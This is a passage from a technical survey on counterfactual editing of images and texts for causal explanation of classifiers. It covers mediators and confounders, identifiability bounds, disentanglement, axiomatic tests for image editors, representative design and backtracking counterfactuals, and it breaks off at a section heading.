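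Other researchers editing these celebrity photographs also let a change to one feature affect others. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) compares several methods on almost 20,000 of the photographs, using a diagram of age, gender, beards and baldness. Each change passes through the diagram before the program edits the image. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) counts an edit as successful when changing a man's age also changes his baldness. Both evaluations also measure how closely the edited image resembles the original. This measure can be misleading if the aim is to find the total effect of age, because an edit that wrongly leaves a man's hair in place looks more like the original than one that correctly removes it.

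### Letting features of a text follow

The same choice arises in texts. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. One collection by Toker and colleagues contains invented interviews with nurses, and the task is to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. In one example, a nurse named James works in a psychiatric department. Changing the nurse's gender to female also moves the nurse to intensive care, because gender affects the department in the equations behind the collection.

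The equations let us separate the two effects. Being male adds 0.5 to the number that is rounded to give the level of violence. It also adds 0.5 to the number that determines the department, and each step up in department adds another 0.5 to the level of violence. Before rounding, the direct effect of gender is therefore 0.5, and the effect through the department is 0.25. Smaller effects run through the nurse's licence and seniority. An editor who changed "James" and "he" but left the nurse in the psychiatric department would miss the effect through the department.

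In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) turn the distinction into instructions for a language model that edits texts. The model should always hold *confounders* fixed, meaning features that affect both the feature under study and the outcome. *Mediators* are features through which the feature under study affects the outcome. The model should let them change if the researcher wants the total effect, and hold them fixed if the researcher wants the direct effect.

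Toker and colleagues tested such instructions on their job applications. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, edit the texts under four sets of instructions, then compared the effects estimated from its edits with those from the texts that their equations had produced. In the equations, a change to one feature carries over to others, so the correct answers were total effects.

| Instructions to the editor | Average error |
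|---|---|
| Change the feature (nothing about the others) | 0.59 |
| Hold confounders fixed and let mediators change | 0.57 |
| Hold confounders fixed (nothing about mediators) | 0.55 |
| Hold all other features fixed | 0.54 |

Gat and colleagues' reasoning implies that letting the mediators change should have given the best results. Toker and colleagues write that it did, but by their own figures, holding everything fixed had the lowest error, even though that instruction aims at the direct effect. Gemini may have estimated poorly how the mediators would respond. A model told to let education follow from gender has to estimate how much education to add or remove, and a wrong estimate can cause more error than leaving education unchanged. The differences are small and come from one collection and three classifiers, but they suggest that instructions alone don't ensure that an edited text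 shows the total effect.

### Dividing a text into three parts

These instructions assume that someone has already listed the other features. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) instead divides the text itself into parts, without specifying in advance which words belong to which part. A is the feature under study, such as a review's sentiment, and Z is the other properties the writer has in mind, such as the review's topic. The text then has three relevant parts.

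- X_A depends only on the feature under study. In a film review, this might be "I loved it" or "I hated it".
- X_Z depends only on the other properties. It might include the plot summary and the names of the actors.
- X_{A∧Z} depends on both together. "Terrifying" is praise for a horror film but not for a children's comedy, so whether a reviewer uses it depends on both the sentiment and the topic.

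Gui and Veitch want to measure the effect that goes through X_A alone. They define it as

CDE = E[ E(Y | X_{A∧Z}, X_Z, do(A = 1)) − E(Y | X_{A∧Z}, X_Z, do(A = 0)) ],

where Y is the reader's response and the outer average is over texts with A = 1. In words, they start with the favourable reviews, keep the plot summary and "terrifying" as they are, and ask how responses would differ if the rest of the sentiment were unfavourable. CDE stands for controlled direct effect, but Gui and Veitch call theirs a variant of Pearl's. It is closer to Pearl's natural direct effect, since the parts that stay fixed keep the values they have in the favourable reviews, and the experimenter doesn't choose a value for them.

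They prove that researchers can estimate this effect from existing texts under three assumptions.

1. *Causal structure.* The writer's A and Z shape the text as described, and the text contains all common causes of the feature that readers perceive and their response. A and Z may be correlated.
2. *Overlap.* 0 < P(A = 1 | X_{A∧Z}, X_Z) < 1. The parts held fixed never settle whether the text has the feature.
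3. *Intention equals perception.* Readers always perceive the feature as the writer intended it.

The second assumption can easily fail in the film example. If reviewers only call a film "terrifying" when they like it, there are no unfavourable reviews containing the word to compare with the favourable ones. The effect then can't be estimated from these reviews unless the researcher counts "terrifying" as part of the sentiment and lets it change.

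Gui and Veitch call their definition of the effect of A reasonable but "not the only possible formalization". It leaves out any effect that sentiment has through X_{A∧Z}. Suppose general praise raises a classifier's score by 0.4 and praise specific to horror films raises it by another 0.2. Their definition gives an effect of 0.4, while rewriting the whole review as if a horror fan had disliked the film would give 0.6. The 0.6 seems closer to what most people mean by the effect of sentiment, because calling a horror film terrifying is a normal way to praise it. The 0.4 is the better answer for someone who wants to know how the classifier responds to praise that would suit any film.

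Gui and Veitch can estimate their effect without finding the three parts. Like Imai and Nakamura, they adjust for a summary that a model learns by predicting responses. Their summary is two predicted responses for each text, one as if the text had the feature and one as if it didn't.

They applied the method to consumer complaints to an American financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After the adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was to make a timely response 20 percentage points more likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 23 points. The choice of what to hold fixed can therefore change the sign of the result. The interval is probably too narrow, because in simulations with a known effect, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% to 87% of the time.

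### How much of the text to hold fixed

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into the feature under study and everything else. The *isolated effect* of a feature is the average difference in response between texts with and without it, when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. Their *natural effect*, which is not Pearl's natural direct effect, instead lets the rest of the text vary with the feature as it normally does. If humorous film scripts also tend to be optimistic, the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of optimism.

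The natural effect corresponds to the 0.32 in the face example. If researchers assign texts to readers at random, it is the causal effect of giving readers a typical humorous script instead of a typical serious one. A scriptwriter can't tell from it whether to add jokes. For experiments that aim to measure the isolated effect, *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) recommends making the texts with and without the feature as similar as possible in other respects.

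Even the isolated effect depends on which distribution the researcher chooses for the rest of the text. Lin and colleagues suggest using either all the texts in the collection or only those that have the feature. For the classifier that adds a further 0.2 for faces that are both old and grey-haired, the isolated effect of age is 0.364 if hair colour is distributed as in the whole collection, where 32% of people have grey hair, and 0.38 if it is distributed as among the old faces.

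Lin and colleagues also adjust for a summary of the remaining text. They describe a trade-off between two measures of the summary's quality, where lower is better for both.

- *Fidelity*, σ², is the average squared error when predicting the response from the feature and the summary. A summary that leaves out optimism will predict badly if readers respond to optimism.
- *Overlap*, ν², is the average squared weight that the texts receive in the estimate. When the researcher uses all the texts, each one's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a text with its summary has the same value of the feature, so surprising texts count for more.

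The squared bias from language the summary omits is at most σ²ν² times two constants that represent how much the omitted language could matter. A more detailed summary usually lowers σ², but it also makes the feature easier to predict, which raises ν².

The more of the remaining text the researcher holds fixed, the less the feature can vary. The collections of film reviews show how fast ν² can grow as a result. If half the reviews of each genre were favourable, every weight would be 2 and ν² would be 4. In the 480/20/20/480 collection, holding the genre fixed gives a ν² of 26, since each of the 40 unusual reviews (praise for horror or criticism of comedy) has a weight of 25. If the summary also included the critic's favourite adjectives and predicted the sentiment with 99% probability, ν² would be about 101. In the collection without any unusual reviews, no finite weight is large enough.

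Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. They then estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for between two and all nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, fidelity improved and overlap got worse. The estimates still came closer to the truth, but overlap was good to begin with.

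A second test used Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Every summary gave a confidence interval wide enough to include both the trial's result and zero. Compressing two of the more detailed summaries to 200 numbers each improved the overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved both estimates into the trial's confidence interval. This modestly supports using less detailed summaries. However, the test is an unusual one for the effects of language, because the feature was which drug the writer had taken, not how the post was worded.

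Other researchers try to improve the overlap by removing the feature from the summary. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) masks the words that define the feature before summarising the text, and reports better overlap and less bias than without masking. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) summarises the whole text first and then removes the information about the feature from the summary. Neither approach should remove everything that helps to predict the feature, because confounders help to predict it too. In the collection with 40 unusual reviews, knowing the genre is enough to guess the sentiment correctly 96% of the time. A summary with no information about sentiment would have to leave out the genre, and the researcher would no longer be holding the topic fixed.

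Editors can write the unusual reviews themselves, but they can also hold too much fixed. They can't make a favourable review unfavourable if they have to keep "terrifying", "superb" and every other word of praise.

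## Can the correct edit be learned from data?

An editor who lets hair colour change with age has to know whose hair would turn grey. A large collection of labelled photographs shows how common grey hair is at each age, but each photograph shows its subject at only one age. Pan and Bareinboim prove that no number of such photographs is enough to determine the correct edit.

Pan and Bareinboim model how images arise using an *augmented structural causal model*, which has two stages. In the first stage, an ordinary structural causal model sets the labelled generative factors, such as gender, age and hair colour. Further noise, in some cases together with the labelled factors, produces unlabelled features such as wrinkles and smiles. In the second stage, a function turns the labelled factors and unlabelled features into pixels. Pan and Bareinboim assume that one can read the labelled factors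 off the image without error.

To sample a counterfactual image from this model, one draws values for all the noise, consistent with a given photograph, then sets age to "old" and runs both stages again with the same noise. Several noise values may fit the same photograph, so the correct edit is usually a probability distribution over images, not a single image.

Pan and Bareinboim first prove that labelled images almost never determine this distribution. In one of their models, ageing turns hair grey. In another, age has no effect on hair, but whatever determines a person's age also affects their chance of having grey hair, as if grey hair came from being born before 1960 rather than from being old. Both models produce the same photographs with the same labels. But if an editor ages a young man without grey hair, his hair should turn grey with probability 0.4 under the first model and 0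 under the second.

A researcher who knows that ageing causes grey hair can rule out the second model by supplying the causal graph. But Pan and Bareinboim also prove that labelled images and the graph together don't determine the distribution. One reason is that the graph leaves open how age affects unlabelled features. Suppose half of the people at every age are smiling. Ageing might leave everyone's expression unchanged, or it might make everyone who is smiling stop and everyone else start. Both possibilities fit the same photographs and graph, even though the second is absurd. The other reason applies even to labelled features such as hair colour.

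### From 0.25 to 0.5

In the face example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Suppose the noise behind hair colour is independent of age. Then 40% of the young people would have grey hair if they were old.

Take 100 young people, of whom 20 have grey hair and 80 don't. If they were all old, 40 would have it. The data don't show which 40. If k of the 20 would still have grey hair, then 40 − k of the other 80 would turn grey, which is a share of (40 − k)/80. Since k can be anything from 0 to 20, the share can be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. More generally, if a is the share of young people with grey hair and b the share of old people, the probability that a young person without grey hair would have it if old lies between

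max(0, (b − a)/(1 − a)) and min(1, b/(1 − a)).

Simple mechanisms produce both ends of the range. Suppose each person has a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of age, and young people have grey hair if u is below 0.2.

| Old people have grey hair if | Young people without grey hair who would have it if old | Young people with grey hair who would keep it if old |
|---|---|---|
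| u is below 0.4 | 25% | 100% |
| a second, independent number is below 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| u is above 0.6 | 50% | 0% |

The middle row is equivalent to the model that Pan and Bareinboim treat as the truth in their example. That model is strange because it implies that 60% of the young people with grey hair would not have grey hair if they were older. Assuming that ageing never reverses greying gives k = 20 and a probability of exactly 0.25. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowledge about hair, not from the photographs.

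An experiment would not narrow the range either. Even if ages could be assigned to people at random, the result would be grey hair in 20% of the young group and 40% of the old group, which is already known. Following the 100 young people into old age would reveal k, provided that their hair in later life is a good guide to what it would be if they were old now.

The three mechanisms differ only in how they relate a person's hair at one age to their hair at the other. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) object that structural causal models require the actual and the imagined world to share all their noise. In their framework, the modeller chooses how much the two worlds share, from nothing to as much as possible. This makes the choice explicit, but the modeller still has to justify it.

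A researcher who only wants the average total effect of age on a classifier can sometimes learn it from the data and the graph, without choosing a mechanism. Suppose again that a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of an old face and 0.2 if the hair is grey. Ageing all the young faces raises their average score by 0.34 under every mechanism, because the number with grey hair always goes from 20 to 40. The choice does matter for the young faces without grey hair, whose average score rises by 0.35 under the first mechanism and 0.40 under the third. The data and the graph would also no longer be enough to learn the average total effect if the classifier responded to unlabelled features that might be confounded with age, such as glasses.

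### Edits that the data allow

Since the correct distribution is out of reach, Pan and Bareinboim aim for a *counterfactual-consistent estimator*. This is a model that meets two conditions.

1. It reproduces the distribution of images and labels in the data.
2. For the features in the user's care set, its counterfactual probabilities lie within the tightest bounds that follow from the labels and the graph.

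Any augmented model that respects the graph and fits the data exactly provably meets both conditions. If the care set consists of gender, age and hair colour, such a model never changes a person's gender when it makes them older. If the person was young and didn't have grey hair, it turns their hair grey with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. An editor that always leaves hair alone fails because it turns hair grey with a probability of 0.

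The guarantee allows any value within the bounds, so two consistent editors can give different answers. It covers only labelled features, so an editor could flip everyone's smile if smiles weren't labelled. It also requires a correct graph and an exact fit, and a network trained on a finite dataset can only approximate that fit.

Pan and Bareinboim tested the idea on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. In one test, large digits are more often red, although neither feature causes the other. Large digits and red digits are both less likely to have a bar. If an editor changes a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the digit must stay red and the bar must disappear with a probability of at least 0.66. Their network stayed within the bounds in all four runs, and the three networks they compared it with did not. One of those often changed the colour, and another always kept the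 bar. However, the bounds can be very wide. In a second test, changing a red 4 with no bar to green should add a bar with a probability between 0.12 and 1, so an editor that always adds a bar and an editor that adds a bar in only one of eight cases are both within the bounds.

These networks learned from a few kinds of labelled images. In *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) try to add causal constraints to large text-to-image generators, which produce attractive edits but often fail to account for how one feature affects another.

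Researchers who want a single answer have to assume more. For a single number, such as the length of someone's hair, it is enough to assume that the noise is independent of age and that more of it always means longer hair. A young person whose hair is longer than that of 90% of young people would then have longer hair than 90% of old people if they were old. An image has no such ranking. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace it with the condition

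⟨f(p, u₁) − f(p, u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0,

where f produces the image, p stands for the labelled causes, and u₁ and u₂ are two values of the noise, each a list of numbers as long as the image's. Roughly, a change in the noise never moves the image in the opposite direction. They look for the function that turns the noise into images while moving it as little as possible, measured by squared distance. If the noise is independent of the labelled causes, and the distributions are smooth enough, exactly one such function fits the data, and it determines the edit. But observational data can't show that real faces arise in this way, and it is hard to see why they should.

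### Finding the features without labels

Everything so far assumes that someone has labelled the features. For several years, researchers hoped that a network could discover them from unlabelled images by learning a *disentangled* representation, a summary of the image in which each number corresponds to one generative factor. An editor could then change one number and leave the rest alone.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning cannot identify the factors that produced a set of images without assumptions about both the network and the data. For any set of independent factors that could have produced the images, infinitely many other sets would produce exactly the same images, and in each of these sets every new factor depends on every old one.

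Suppose, for example, that the logarithms of a rectangle's width and height are independent and follow the same bell curve. Their sum gives the rectangle's size and their difference gives its elongation, and these are also independent and follow a bell curve. A collection of rectangles therefore doesn't show whether its factors are width and height or size and elongation. Yet changing only the width changes both size and elongation. Moran and Aragam note that statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit.

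Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven collections of images with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. The method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the networks that separated the factors well without using labels.

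The theorem does not rule out methods that use more information. Moran and Aragam describe two options, restricting the form of the model or collecting data under different conditions. Cell biologists, for example, can switch off a gene or add a drug and then photograph the cells again.

Suppose someone supplies a second collection of rectangles and says that only one factor was changed. In this collection, the logarithm of width varies twice as much as before, while the distribution of height is the same. Size and elongation both vary more than before, and they now have a correlation of 0.6. Width and height are therefore the better description, because only one of them changed.

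Proofs of this kind now exist for more realistic cases. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the factors affect one another linearly and that the data are a linear mixture of them. One intervention on each factor is then enough to recover them all, but if any factor has none, different models can fit the data equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linearity and proves that, under some further conditions, two different interventions on each factor are enough, even if nobody knows which factor each intervention changed. The order and scale of the recovered factors remain arbitrary, so someone still has to look at the images to work out what each factor is.

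The recovered factors are also whatever the interventions changed one at a time, which may not be the features that people have names for. If the second collection had come from zooming in and out, the method would have recovered size and elongation, which would have been no use to an editor who wanted to change the width. If a drug makes cells both larger and rounder, the method may treat the two changes as one factor. If a newspaper tells its critics to be kinder, their verdicts and their tone may both change, and a factor recovered from their reviews might be kindness rather than sentiment.

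### Checks on image editors

When the correct edit is unknown, researchers check for properties that any correct edit should have. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three of Pearl's axioms for counterfactuals into tests.

- *Composition*: if the requested change is no change at all, the editor returns the original image.
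- *Effectiveness*: the edited image has the requested feature.
- *Reversibility*: making a change and then undoing it restores the original image.

Monteiro and colleagues' results on coloured digits show that an editor needs to do well on all of them. The distances are average differences between pixels, so lower is better.

| Editor | Distance after requesting no change | Shows the requested digit | Distance after changing the digit and changing it back |
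|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the original and draws a new digit | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Trained editor | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |

The useless editor in the first row gets a perfect score on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the tests can show one editor is better than another only if it wins on all three. Repeating a test can also reveal damage that doesn't show up in a single round. After ten requests for no change, the trained editor's images were at a distance of 17.4 from the originals, almost as far as newly drawn digits.

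A measure of effectiveness is only as reliable as the classifier that checks for the requested feature. A classifier that judges age by hair colour would accept an edit that greyed the hair but left the face young. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the classifier on data in which colour and digit were confounded, its accuracy at recognising digits fell from 99% to 91%, although the ranking of the editors hardly changed.

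Reversibility is a fair requirement only if the edit loses no information. Many different beards correspond to the same clean-shaven face, so an editor that removes a beard correctly may be unable to restore the same one. An editor can also meet this requirement by hiding traces of the beard in the pixels, which would make the clean-shaven image worse.

Within these limits, a correct editor has to pass the tests, but passing them doesn't show that an editor is correct, because, as *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) notes, the axioms hold in all causal models, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are only five photographs of young people, one with grey hair, and five of old people, two with grey hair. An editor pairs each young photograph with a different old one and swaps them on request. It passes all three tests perfectly with any of the 120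 pairings. In 48 of them, one of the four young people without grey hair turns grey, and in the other 72, two do. These proportions are the two ends of the range from 0.25 to 0.5.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* proves a general version of this for effectiveness. If two editors always produce the requested features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. The paper also describes an editor that passes the composition test by construction. This editor changes the image by the difference between a generator's outputs for the old and new features, so if the features are the same, the image doesn't change, whatever the generator has learned about faces.

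The alternative is to run the generator backwards to find noise that reproduces the photograph, and then forwards with the new features. This noise may differ from the noise in the process that produced the person's face. *Causal-Adapter* uses this approach and reports that its edits are largely reversible, but warns that this is no formal guarantee of correctness. In a comparison on brain scans, where the task was to enlarge the fluid-filled cavities, this approach achieved 82% of the requested change and the other method 47%. But after the change was undone, its images were about nine times as far from the originals as the other method's. The tests can reveal such trade-offs, but they miss some plain failures. One generator in the same study gave many different people similar faces, and neither effectiveness nor the measured distance from the original revealed it.

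A simulator with known factors allows a direct test, because its equations give the correct edit. Toker and colleagues do this with collections of texts, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues do it with ellipses. In the ellipse test, the noise is the shape of the ellipse, and the data contain one point on each ellipse and that point's angle. The task is to work out where the point would have been at every other angle, which traces the whole ellipse. When the angle was independent of the shape, an earlier method had an average error of 607%, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' method had an error of under 1%. The earlier method used an invertible model, so it should have passed the composition and reversibility tests despite its large errors.

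Not every simulator tests the hard part of editing. Monteiro and colleagues also used 480,000 computer-generated images of simple objects, in which six labelled factors determine every pixel. An editor can get these right by ignoring the original and drawing a new image from the labels, whereas a photograph of a face contains many details that no label covers. Anyone building a face simulator would have to include those details and also write an equation for grey hair. Their choice among the three mechanisms in the table would determine whether the correct answer was 0.25, 0.4 or 0.5.

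## Must the edited input be one that could occur naturally?

Using the right causal model to make a face older produces a face that could exist, but many other edits produce inputs that wouldn't occur naturally. A cue-conflict image may show a cat with an elephant's skin, and an edited review might praise a horror film in the name of a critic who pans all of them. Psychologists were debating experiments on unnatural cases long before anyone ran them on classifiers.

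### Tied and untied variables

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, criticised the standard experiment, which varies one thing and holds everything else constant. One of his examples is the Galton bar, on which people compare the lengths of two lines. Both lines are equally far from the eye, so the longer line always casts the longer image on the retina. The experimenter has *artificially tied* real size to retinal size, so the results can't show which one people respond to. In another example, which he took from the psychologist Edwin Holt, every movement "southward" is also a movement "over the green field", so nobody can tell from the movements which description matters.

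Experimenters can also *artificially untie* variables that normally go together. Brunswik did this when he asked students to judge the intelligence and personality of 46 soldiers from photographs. The soldiers all wore the same clothing and stood at attention, which removed any natural connection between how people dress and what they are like. He accepted this because their faces and characters still varied naturally. But he thought it would be absurd to select people so that intelligence rose in equal steps while forehead height stayed constant, because the resulting combinations of traits would be too unnatural to show how people judge one another.

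He had evidence that such artificial conditions can mislead. In an experiment by Holaday, ten people judged the sizes of objects at different distances. A score of 1 means they judged by real size, and 0 means they judged by the size of the image on the retina.

| Viewing conditions | Both eyes | One eye |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Through tubes that narrow the view | 0.81 | 0.79 |
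| Twilight | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Dim squares in a darkroom, slight head movements | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Dim squares in a darkroom, head on a chin rest | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Closing one eye made no difference under normal conditions, because other cues to distance compensated. In the darkroom with the head still, closing one eye nearly eliminated the ability to judge real size. Both results are correct, but an experimenter who had worked only in the darkroom might have concluded that people need two eyes to judge size in everyday life.

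### Representative design and its costs

In Brunswik's alternative, *representative design*, the experimenter samples situations from the environment, leaves their natural correlations alone, and separates the variables afterwards with statistical methods such as partial correlation. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe a study Brunswik published in 1944. An experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. By their account, the study covered 180 situations.

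Brunswik complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but generalised freely from a few laboratory situations. Without a sample of situations, he wrote, an experimenter can't tell whether an experiment is typical or "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) recommend sampling situations as a realistic way to get results that generalise.

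Sampling existing reviews can require many more cases than editing them. In the 480/20/20/480 collection of film reviews, a random sample of 100 would contain about four reviews whose sentiment is unusual for their topic, while an editor can produce 50 such reviews for a set of 100. A sample of any size from the collection without unusual reviews would contain none.

McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains why rare cases are so valuable. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how an admissions committee weighs test scores against grades. Applicants who are strong or weak in both reveal almost nothing, because the committee would rank them the same way whatever weights it used. The most informative pair is an applicant with the top test score of 1600 and a grade average of 0, and one with a score of 400 and a perfect average of 4. Such applicants are absurd, and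 experts asked to judge them may dismiss the whole exercise. McClelland suggests limiting the cases to plausible extremes, or adding a few such cases to a smaller representative sample. An applicant with a score of 1450 and an average of 2.85 could exist, and is likely to bring out disagreements within the committee that ordinary applicants don't.

Representative design also requires choosing a population of situations. For a review classifier, this might be the training collection, the reviews it will receive next year, or all film reviews on the web. A favourable horror review may be absent from the training collection but common on the web. We therefore can't say whether an edited review "could occur naturally" until we specify the process that generates the reviews.

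### Why an intervention need not be likely

Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention don't require the result to be likely, or ever to have happened before. In the barometer example, the needle never naturally points to "low" on a high-pressure day. Someone who pushes it there creates this combination, and the probability of a storm stays at 10%, which shows that the needle doesn't cause storms. An experimenter who allowed only natural combinations could never separate the needle's effect from that of the pressure.

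Brunswik's objection to tied variables supports such interventions, even though untying the variables produces an input that is unnatural by the standards of the data. He also objected to untied variables, which is a reason for caution about how far the result will generalise.

### Changing a law or changing the past

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formally defines two interpretations of the question "what if this critic had liked the film?" If everything follows from causal laws and earlier conditions, the critic's opinion could have been different only if a law or the earlier conditions had been different. An *interventional counterfactual*, the kind Pearl defines, keeps the earlier conditions and replaces a law. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the laws and changes the earlier conditions, preferably as little as possible.

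Their numerical example has three equations, which can be read as a simple model of film reviews:

- quality of the film = a number from outside the model
- critic's opinion = quality + mood
- praise in the review = quality + opinion + style

Suppose the quality is 1, the opinion is 2 and the praise is 2. Then the mood must be 1 and the style must be −1. If the opinion had been 3, the other values could have been as follows.

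| | Quality | Mood | Opinion | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervene on the opinion | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtrack to the mood | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtrack to the film | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtrack equally to both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the opinion is 3 because someone set it to 3, and the mood no longer affects it. In the last three rows, the opinion is still the sum of quality and mood.

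The intervention gives a single answer, but infinitely many combinations of quality and mood add up to 3. Choosing among them requires a measure of how easily each condition could have been different. In the example, von Kügelgen and colleagues use bell curves centred on the actual values. If r is the variance for quality divided by the variance for mood, the expected quality is 1 + r/(1 + r) and the expected praise is 3 + r/(1 + r). When r is 1, these are the values in the last row of the table. If moods change more easily than films, so that r is 0.25, the expected quality is 1.2 and the expected praise is 3.2.

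With the intervention, one more point of opinion adds one point of praise. Backtracking to the film adds two, because the better film also raises praise directly. A backtracking edit is therefore usually not an intervention on the feature it is meant to change. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing with images of handwritten digits, in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. When asked for a brighter digit, the paper's program also makes the strokes thicker. If a classifier then changed its answer, either feature could be the reason.

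The problem is worst when features are completely confounded. If a critic's opinion always follows from the genre, the only way to get a favourable opinion without breaking that law is to change the horror film into a comedy. A classifier's response to the resulting review can't show whether the classifier is using sentiment or topic. Backtracking also can't reveal the direction of causation, because if two variables always match, it gives the same answers whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

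Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking suits diagnosis, where the question is what would probably have been different beforehand, but they don't propose it as a replacement for interventions. Its answers also stay closer to the data, which they consider desirable when explaining a decision to someone who wants to understand or contest it. But if a bank tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more to get a loan, they think an interventional counterfactual is right, because the bank has to work out how the extra income would affect the applicant's savings. Psychologists have found that people use both kinds of counterfactual. People are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most don't when asked about its effects.

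### Backtracking only as far as necessary

As a compromise, *natural counterfactuals* change a feature directly if the result is plausible, and otherwise change earlier conditions just enough to make it plausible.

In the review example, moods follow a bell curve, and only about one in twenty is more than 2 away from zero. Suppose moods between -2 and 2 count as plausible. An opinion of 3 about a film of quality 1 requires a mood of 2, so no backtracking is necessary and the praise is 3, the same as under the intervention. An opinion of 3.5 would require a mood of 2.5, which is too unusual. The natural counterfactual therefore raises the film's quality to 1.5, which gives a praise of 4. The intervention would give 3.5, and backtracking that splits the change equally between quality and mood would give 4.25.

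The two approaches can be combined in other ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a rule by the philosopher Tyrus Fisher that reverses the order of preference, intervening only when no change to earlier conditions would produce the required result. They also give a formula that weighs how common a set of conditions is against how close it is to what actually happened, and the user decides how much each counts.

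The plausibility threshold can determine whether an edit isolates a feature. In the collection with 20 favourable horror reviews, 4% of the horror reviews are favourable. With a threshold of 1%, an editor can change the sentiment alone, but with a threshold of 5%, the editor has to change the topic too. If no horror review is favourable, the editor has to change the topic at any threshold. Natural counterfactuals therefore stop isolating a feature when confounding is at its worst, which is when an experiment is most needed.

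### Combinations that a model has never met

When the perceiver is a trained model, we have a better reason to prefer natural inputs. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the laws of the weather, so the experiment shows how pressure and the needle always behave. But a classifier's response to a favourable horror review comes from a function that training may have fitted only to other kinds of review. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) describes an unfamiliar input as sharing some patterns with the training data and having others that played no part in selecting the model. Training therefore didn't constrain how the model responds to those other patterns.

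*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how inputs that could not occur naturally can distort a common test of feature importance. The test shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a table and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If the table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant. The score then depends on what the model happens to predict for pregnant men.

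In Hooker and Mentch's simplest simulation, the outcome equals the first of two features plus a little noise. The second feature has no influence on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 cases. Where there were data, the forest roughly ignored the second feature. But almost no case combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. For such a combination, each tree based its prediction on cases where both features were high or both were low, so the forest's prediction depended on the second feature too. Shuffling creates many of these combinations, so it makes an irrelevant feature look important.

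They also simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, five of which had equal influence. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked the features correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with 20% more influence. The linear models still ranked the features correctly because the simulated relationship was linear, so they extrapolated correctly. More data reduced the error, but at high correlations it didn't disappear even with 5,000 cases.

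Recent studies also find that models are unreliable in such regions. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues also blame extrapolation and propose three methods that reduce or eliminate it. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) reports that pure machine-learning models predict well within the range of their training data but fail outside it. Models constrained by theory are biased within that range but generally transfer better.

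However, a model's responses to inputs unlike its training data are not necessarily random. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 separately trained models that classify strings of parentheses. On unfamiliar kinds of string, the models clustered around a few systematic rules. But some applied a crude heuristic only to the unfamiliar strings, so their responses, though consistent, would have given a wrong idea of how they handled ordinary strings.

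### Two ways to read a strange response

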